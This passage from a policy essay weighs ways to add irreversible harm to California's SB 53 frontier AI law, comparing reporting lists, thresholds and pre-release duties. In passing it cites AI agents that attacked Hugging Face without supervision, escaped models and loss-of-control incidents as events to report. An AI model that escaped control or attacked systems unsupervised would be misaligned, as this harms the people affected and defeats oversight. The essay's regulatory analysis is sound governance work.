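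The time limit is hard to set because ten years is a short time for a forest to recover but far too long for a hospital to go without electricity. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms avoid a single figure by requiring each firm to set a maximum recovery time for its critical systems and a limit on data loss. A bank might allow four hours for card payments and a week for its archive. An AI statute could likewise set different recovery times for infrastructure, records and ecosystems.

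A fixed limit on repair costs loses value to inflation, and it classes damage as irreversible if repairs cost $1.1 billion, even if the company responsible could easily pay. A ratio of repair cost to value works worse, because breaking a cheap mug would count as irreversible damage if the repair cost more than the mug was worth.

The drafter also has to say what state the repair must reach. Gomez and colleagues borrow from the cleanup of polluted land, where regulators may require only that a site be clean enough for its next use, such as a car park. They call the accepted endpoint a "target state" and count as irreversible only the harm that remains once people have reached it. This makes the test practical, but the target has to be negotiated. For example, if a river loses its wild salmon and officials restock it with hatchery fish, biologists may not accept the result even if anglers do.

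### Four questions about recovery

Irreversibility is the seventh of the eight criteria in Gomez and colleagues' sequence. An assessor works through four questions in order:

1. Can anyone halt the process that is doing the harm?
2. Can the responsible company or agency regain the ability to direct, modify or shut down the system?
3. Can engineers recover the earlier technical state, such as uncorrupted weights and training data?
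4. Can society recover its earlier state, including public trust, markets and democratic institutions?

The assessor can usually answer the first question within hours and the second within days or weeks, but the third may take months and the fourth years. The order matters because nobody can judge whether control is recoverable while the system is still spreading, and engineers can't restore a system that nobody controls.

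For each question, the assessor estimates D, the share of the change that people can't recover, from 0 to 1. If an attack corrupts 10,000 hospital records and staff can rebuild 9,000, D is 0.1 for the third question. Nobody knows this on the day of the attack, so the assessor uses the highest D consistent with the evidence, which might be 1 until someone has tested the backups. The paper justifies this by quasi-option value, because officials who downgrade an incident too early lose responses that they can't get back. A statute could copy the rule by treating damage as irreversible until the developer shows otherwise. The drawback would be some alarming first reports about damage that engineers repair in a week.

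The main example is Pravda, a Russian-linked network of websites that publishes about 3.6 million articles a year and has seeded chatbots' training data with propaganda. Companies can block individual sites, but new ones appear. No single organization controls all the affected training, and removing the material would require companies across the industry to retrain their models. Nobody knows how to restore readers' trust. A single yes-or-no question about irreversibility would not show that people can at least partly contain the spread.

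If the answer to the second question is that nobody can restore control, the assessor must set D to 1 for the third and fourth questions too. This rule makes sense for a dangerous model that has escaped. But if thieves copy a model that can do little beyond writing advertisements, the developer permanently loses control of that copy, and the assessor must class society's losses as total even though society has lost nothing.

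The criteria avoid this result by using a list of events to deal with theft, the most awkward case, before the assessor reaches the questions about recovery. Stolen weights go straight to the highest level if the model, without its safeguards, would significantly help people misuse it and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.

An assessor applies the irreversibility criterion only if the harm falls below the "severe" level and the incident isn't spreading in a way that needs international help. The incident then escalates if any part of the harm is irreversible and that part has consequences in another country. Without the cross-border condition, a single death would be enough to escalate an incident. A state legislature has no use for that condition, so it would need some other way to exclude small losses.

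The paper offers a formula that could serve as a starting point:

I = (C × N × D) + C_r

C is the cost per affected person or organization, N is the number affected, and C_r is the cost of reaching a new normal. If the 10,000 corrupted records cost $2,000 each and the hospital spends $3 million on a new system, the impairment I is $5 million. The formula gives little weight to a small permanent loss, much as Sunstein's "amplifier" would. But the researchers offer it only as an explanation for regulators and don't use it for the first decision, when most of the figures are guesses.

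They acknowledge that assessors may disagree about what is feasible, since a rich country may be able to restore something that a poor one can't. Their test on ten incidents also shows little about the criterion by itself, because irreversibility alone never decided a case. In the cases where it contributed, the incidents also formed a pattern and had spread across borders.

### Duseja's baseline and its four tracks

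*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes a "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline", a line past which compensation and repairs are no longer enough and governments should impose safeguards in advance. It calls harm "effectively irreversible" if restoring functional equivalence isn't feasible within a time that matters for governance. For example, if a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher, she reaches functional equivalence when she clears her name and returns to a similar job, even though the episode happened, but not if schools keep finding the story and rejecting her.

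Irreversibility alone doesn't put a harm past the baseline. The harm must also change trust or reputations across many decisions, and it must spread faster than a central correction could contain it. Duseja sorts harms into four tracks:

- For harm from a product that people can repair, the ordinary remedies apply, such as fixing the product and paying the victim.
- For harm that is irreversible but localized, the company is strictly liable, so the teacher wouldn't have to prove that it was careless.
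- For harm that is irreversible and systemic, such as a flood of synthetic misinformation, companies must build in precautions. These are human oversight that investigators can trace, limits on how uncertain a system may be in certain decisions, features that slow users down, and records of where content came from.
- For job losses caused by AI that works as intended, governments use economic policy to help workers move.

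The legal response to a permanent loss can depend on its size. The law can require compensation for small losses and set rules in advance for large ones, so it doesn't have to treat every permanent loss as a disaster.

The baseline fits frontier AI law less well because Duseja built it around misinformation, defamation and job losses. A secret theft of model weights falls short of the baseline, however dangerous the model is, because it has not yet harmed anyone or changed anyone's reputation. A nerve agent attack that kills 51 people in one station might count as localized. The families could then sue more easily, but the developer would have no new duty before an attack.

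Neither proposal gives a figure for time or cost. Duseja presents the baseline as a design based on existing research and a comparison of legal texts, so it doesn't show that officials could apply it consistently. Gomez and colleagues say that exercises with other groups of assessors would strengthen their findings. Nobody has yet shown that either test would have led a company or regulator to act earlier than it did.

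### Adding "or irreversible damage" to the definition

The simplest amendment would add irreversible damage to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as an alternative to the thresholds of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would still have to contribute in one of the ways the definition lists.

The nerve agent attack that kills 40 people would now be reportable, and so would one that kills a single person. An engineer who warns the Attorney General that a model could help kill 30 people would gain SB 53's whistleblower protection, because that protection depends on the same definition. The state could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies too, because OpenAI's agents attacked without supervision and nobody can make the exposed datasets secret again.

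But the amendment would still not cover the stolen weights, because SB 53's list does not include theft by people. It would cover an escaped model, which is on the list, but only after the model had done some damage.

It would also catch trivial events. If an unsupervised model breaks into a shop's database and leaks one customer's home address, the leak can't be undone, so a catastrophic risk has arguably materialized. The developer would have to file the same kind of report as for a massacre. The list would at least exclude ordinary accidents, such as a delivery robot killing a pedestrian, because they aren't murder or cyberattacks.

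Changing the wording to "serious and irreversible" would exclude a leaked address, but a court would then have to decide which harms are serious. Before any case reached court, the developer's staff would have 15 days to decide whether anyone could repair the damage in ten years.

### Lower numbers for permanent harm

A legislature could keep the existing numbers and add lower ones for irreversible harm, such as more than 10 casualties or more than $100 million in property damage. Death is irreversible, so 11 deaths would always meet the lower threshold. The threshold of 50 would apply only to injuries from which people recover. A drafter who wanted that result could write "more than 10 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries" and leave out the word "irreversible".

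The change would make more difference to property. If an unsupervised attack destroyed $120 million of seismic records from oil fields that have since been drained, the loss would qualify because nobody could collect the records again. Burning down $120 million of warehouses would not qualify, because they can be rebuilt. If the attack destroyed $120 million of discontinued machines, newer ones could probably do the same work, so the functional equivalence requirement would exclude the loss.

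This design would wrongly catch very little, but it still measures harm by counting people and dollars. It would therefore miss the frog with no market price and stolen weights that nobody has used.

Doctors and valuers would have to make most of the judgements. Some victims of a nerve agent may seem to recover and then develop lasting damage months later, so a developer couldn't count the permanent injuries within 15 days. The worst-case rule from Gomez and colleagues would solve this if the statute treated every serious injury as permanent until a doctor said otherwise, but in practice that would lower the threshold for injuries to 10 as well.

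### A list of events to report before any harm

The World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. The legislature could make a similar list for AI. Gomez and colleagues would include expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and any case where a developer can't confirm that it could correct or shut down a system. LawAI's proposed amendments also cover autonomous cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure.

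A list like this would catch the stolen weights, the escaped model and the break-in at Hugging Face on the day the developer found out. It would also catch both nerve agent attacks, and could do so before anyone died if the developer noticed that its model had helped. The published model that later proves dangerous is harder to catch because its developer can't see what strangers do with their copies. The list would therefore need a separate entry for discovering that an already public model can help with a weapon.

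The statute wouldn't have to use the word "irreversible." Legislators would decide once, in advance, which events may leave people unable to regain control, and a company would only have to recognize the event. Smallpox, though, is easier to recognize than some AI events. A laboratory can confirm it, and the disease is extinct in nature, so a single case is always extraordinary. The theft of a frontier model's weights is similar, since someone has either taken the files or not. "Loss of control" is much less clear. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers first agree on a definition of the term and on criteria for detecting it, and finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response.

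Some reports would turn out to be about harmless events, such as the theft of a weak model or an agent that briefly probes the wrong server. LawAI's version would cover the theft of any unreleased weights. Gomez and colleagues would require reports only for models that could significantly help with misuse, which would reduce the number of reports but let developers dispute whether a model meets that test. Limiting the list to frontier models would exclude most weak models without requiring a judgement, but LawAI warned that it might also have excluded the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

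The burden looks tolerable, since a small office could have read the reports in a few days if OpenAI had reported all 80 cases in California's complaint. Companies may fear that each report will become evidence against them. Aviation deals with this through a rule that investigators try to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and a state could similarly bar the use of incident reports to prove fault.

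The list would need regular revision as models change. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's yearly review of prohibited AI practices as a precedent.

### A duty before the developer's own irreversible act

The last design applies to a developer's own decisions, such as publishing a frontier model's weights. Before doing so, a large developer might have to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, publish the results, and serve the model through its own interface for six months.

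The EU already regulates dangerous industrial sites in a similar way. Under its Seveso III directive, a site's duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance it holds, so the operator has to write an accident-prevention policy before an accident happens.

Of the four designs, only this one would affect the published model before its weights were public. In the earlier example, biologists discovered the danger eight months after release, so a six-month wait would have helped only if the extra testing had revealed it sooner. The wait would not address theft, and it would add no protection for a model that is never published.

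An irreversibility trigger would also delay harmless models, probably far more often than dangerous ones. Exempting any release that is no more capable than the same developer's last public model would let routine corrections go out without delay. The statute should also name the acts it covers, because "any irreversible act" is too broad when everything anyone does is in some sense irreversible. Besides publication, it could cover handing weights to a partner outside the state's reach, or deleting logs that investigators would need after an incident.

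Anyone can check whether weights are public, and enforcing a fixed waiting period requires no judgement. Judging whether the tests were good enough is harder, and SB 53 doesn't assign that task to any official. If the statute let the state forbid a release because of the test results, some agency would need staff who could assess them.

The table compares the four designs on the eight events. Each entry describes what the design would add to SB 53.

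| Event | "Or irreversible damage" | Lower numbers for permanent harm | List of events | Duty before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Arguably reportable, for the lost secrecy | No | Reportable | No |
| Stolen weights, no known injury | No | No | Reportable | No |
| Escaped model, no injury | Not until it does damage | Not until it does enough damage | Reportable | No |
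| Published weights later prove dangerous | Reportable after one death | Reportable after 11 deaths | Reportable if the list includes the discovery | Tests and a delay before release |
| $1.2 billion outage, repaired in a week | Only if a model attacked and destroyed something for good | Very unlikely | Reportable if a model attacked on its own | No |
| Nerve agent attack that kills 40 | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable, perhaps before the attack | Only if the attacker used published weights |
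| Engineered disease wipes out a frog | Only if the disease counts as a biological weapon | No | Only if the disease counts as a biological weapon | No |
| Psychological harm or fake sexual images | No | No | No | No |

None of the designs covers the psychological harm or the fake images, because SB 53's list and the proposed list of events both deal with weapons, attacks and loss of control. Regulators would need to monitor the rate of such harms, as Gomez and colleagues suggest.

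### The case for numbers alone

There is a reasonable case for leaving the thresholds as they are, because a company that faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation should be able to find out beforehand what the law covers. Its engineers can estimate whether an attack might kill more than 50 people, but they can't know in advance what damage a judge will consider irreversible.

Environmental lawyers could work with vague terms because courts decided many disputes over them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their incidents are confidential. California's courts might hear one relevant case in ten years, so a vaguely worded irreversibility trigger might never acquire a settled meaning.

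High numbers also keep the law narrow. A regulator can't stretch "more than 50" to cover a chatbot's embarrassing answers, so companies are less likely to oppose the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had an open-ended clause on harms of comparable severity, though he had other objections. He signed SB 53, which had only numbers and a list.

New York adopted the same numbers, and so did a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). A company can therefore prepare one analysis for several governments, and California would give up that uniformity if it added a test of its own. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, made a related point at a panel in December,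 warning that different state definitions of AI products create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Much of this is an argument against adding the bare word "irreversible" to the definition, and there isn't a good answer to it. It is a weaker argument against the list of events. A security team knows whether someone has copied its weights, but nobody knows how many people will die as a result, so the list gives fairer notice than the death-toll threshold. An Attorney General could also prove a theft more easily than a foreseeable risk of 51 deaths.

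SB 53's thresholds are also less predictable than they look, because the law leaves some terms undefined and gives no figure for likelihood. Most of a developer's uncertainty comes from those gaps, and adding one clearly defined event to the reporting rules wouldn't make them worse.

Legislators could keep numerical thresholds but count more than deaths and dollars. The EU's rules for financial firms use the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, the number of countries involved and the cost. An AI law could measure irreversibility without using the word, by counting the days until a hospital reopens or the records that nobody recovers. This would work well for damaged infrastructure but not for stolen weights, because nobody can count copies they don't know about.

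The worry that a list will grow has no complete answer either. Once companies must report theft, a legislator may want to add every jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards). Lists tend to attract additions, though numbers can change too, as California's move from 100 casualties to 50 showed.

### Objections from open-model developers

Developers who publish weights would object most strongly to the duty before release. They could say that it singles them out when closed models differ only in degree, since criminals trick hosted models into giving dangerous answers and hackers can steal closed weights. This is partly right, and a state that regulated only publication would be ignoring theft. But only a company that hosts its model can still withdraw it, and RAND notes that open models are also harder to monitor, because people can use and modify them unseen. These are reasons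 to ask the questions before release.

Another objection is that publication may add no danger if an equally capable model is already public, perhaps from a company abroad. A delay required by California would then burden users without protecting anyone. The best answer is an exemption for developers who can show that a comparable model is already available. The duty would then apply mainly to the first model to reach a new level of danger, when waiting is most useful. However, developers would have a reason to describe every rival model as comparable.

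Fei-Fei Li's objection to SB 1047 was that developers can't control a model once they release it. That objection has less force here, because the duty ends at publication and the developer isn't responsible for other people's copies afterwards. Likewise, a report under the list of events would require the developer to state what it knows, and wouldn't require it to recover anything.

Small laboratories and universities worry that rules meant for large companies will also bind them. Limiting the duty to large frontier developers would exempt nearly all of them. It would also exempt a well-funded startup with little revenue, which might be the kind of company that publishes a powerful model to attract attention.

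A legislature can't fully answer the objection about lost benefits, because some harmless models will arrive six months late and some researchers will lose that time. A developer might also challenge a mandatory delay as a restriction on speech, and the outcome is hard to predict. A duty to test and publish the results, without the delay, would be easier to defend but would give less protection.

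### Who could make the change

California's legislature would have to amend the statute to add an irreversibility trigger, and the governor would have to sign the bill. The Department of Technology can't add one through its annual review, which covers only who is regulated.

Any of the four designs could begin that way. The list of events is furthest along, because Newsom's expert panel recommended wider incident reporting in November. But Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the panel's proposals will depend on the legislature and a new governor.

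New York's new office could also try to use its rulemaking power to ask developers about stolen weights, and perhaps to require them to publish test results before an open release. It couldn't change the casualty and dollar thresholds, because they are in the statute. A rule on theft would be more likely to survive a lawsuit from companies if it created a separate reporting category and left the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged.

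### Federal preemption in December 2026

A federal law could override either state's amendment, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that preempts state AI safety laws. The Senate earlier rejected a broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Justice Department set it up in January, but by May several other steps had stalled, including the Commerce Department's review of "onerous" state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado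 rewrote its act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override a state law, and no court has settled the point.

In a framework published in March, the White House also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). A state duty on developers before they publish weights would be hard to fit within those limits.

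Section 9(b) of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed that wording, California probably couldn't later add a list of reportable events or require developers to publish test results before a release. A waiting period might survive because it doesn't clearly fall into any of those three areas, but companies would surely contest it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, criticized a three-year preemption provision in the proposed federal act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December panel. But he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are most of what SB 53 covers.

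On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, in which the federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. Her party will control the new Congress in January, with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Trump could veto the result, so a federal law would still need Republican support.

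Even under a floor, someone would have to decide whether a state's rule was more protective than the federal one. A state law that added events to the federal reporting duty would pass easily. A state that replaced the casualty figure with a test of irreversibility would have a harder case, because its law would cover some events that the federal law didn't and leave out some that it did, possibly including the $1.2 billion outage that engineers repaired in a week.
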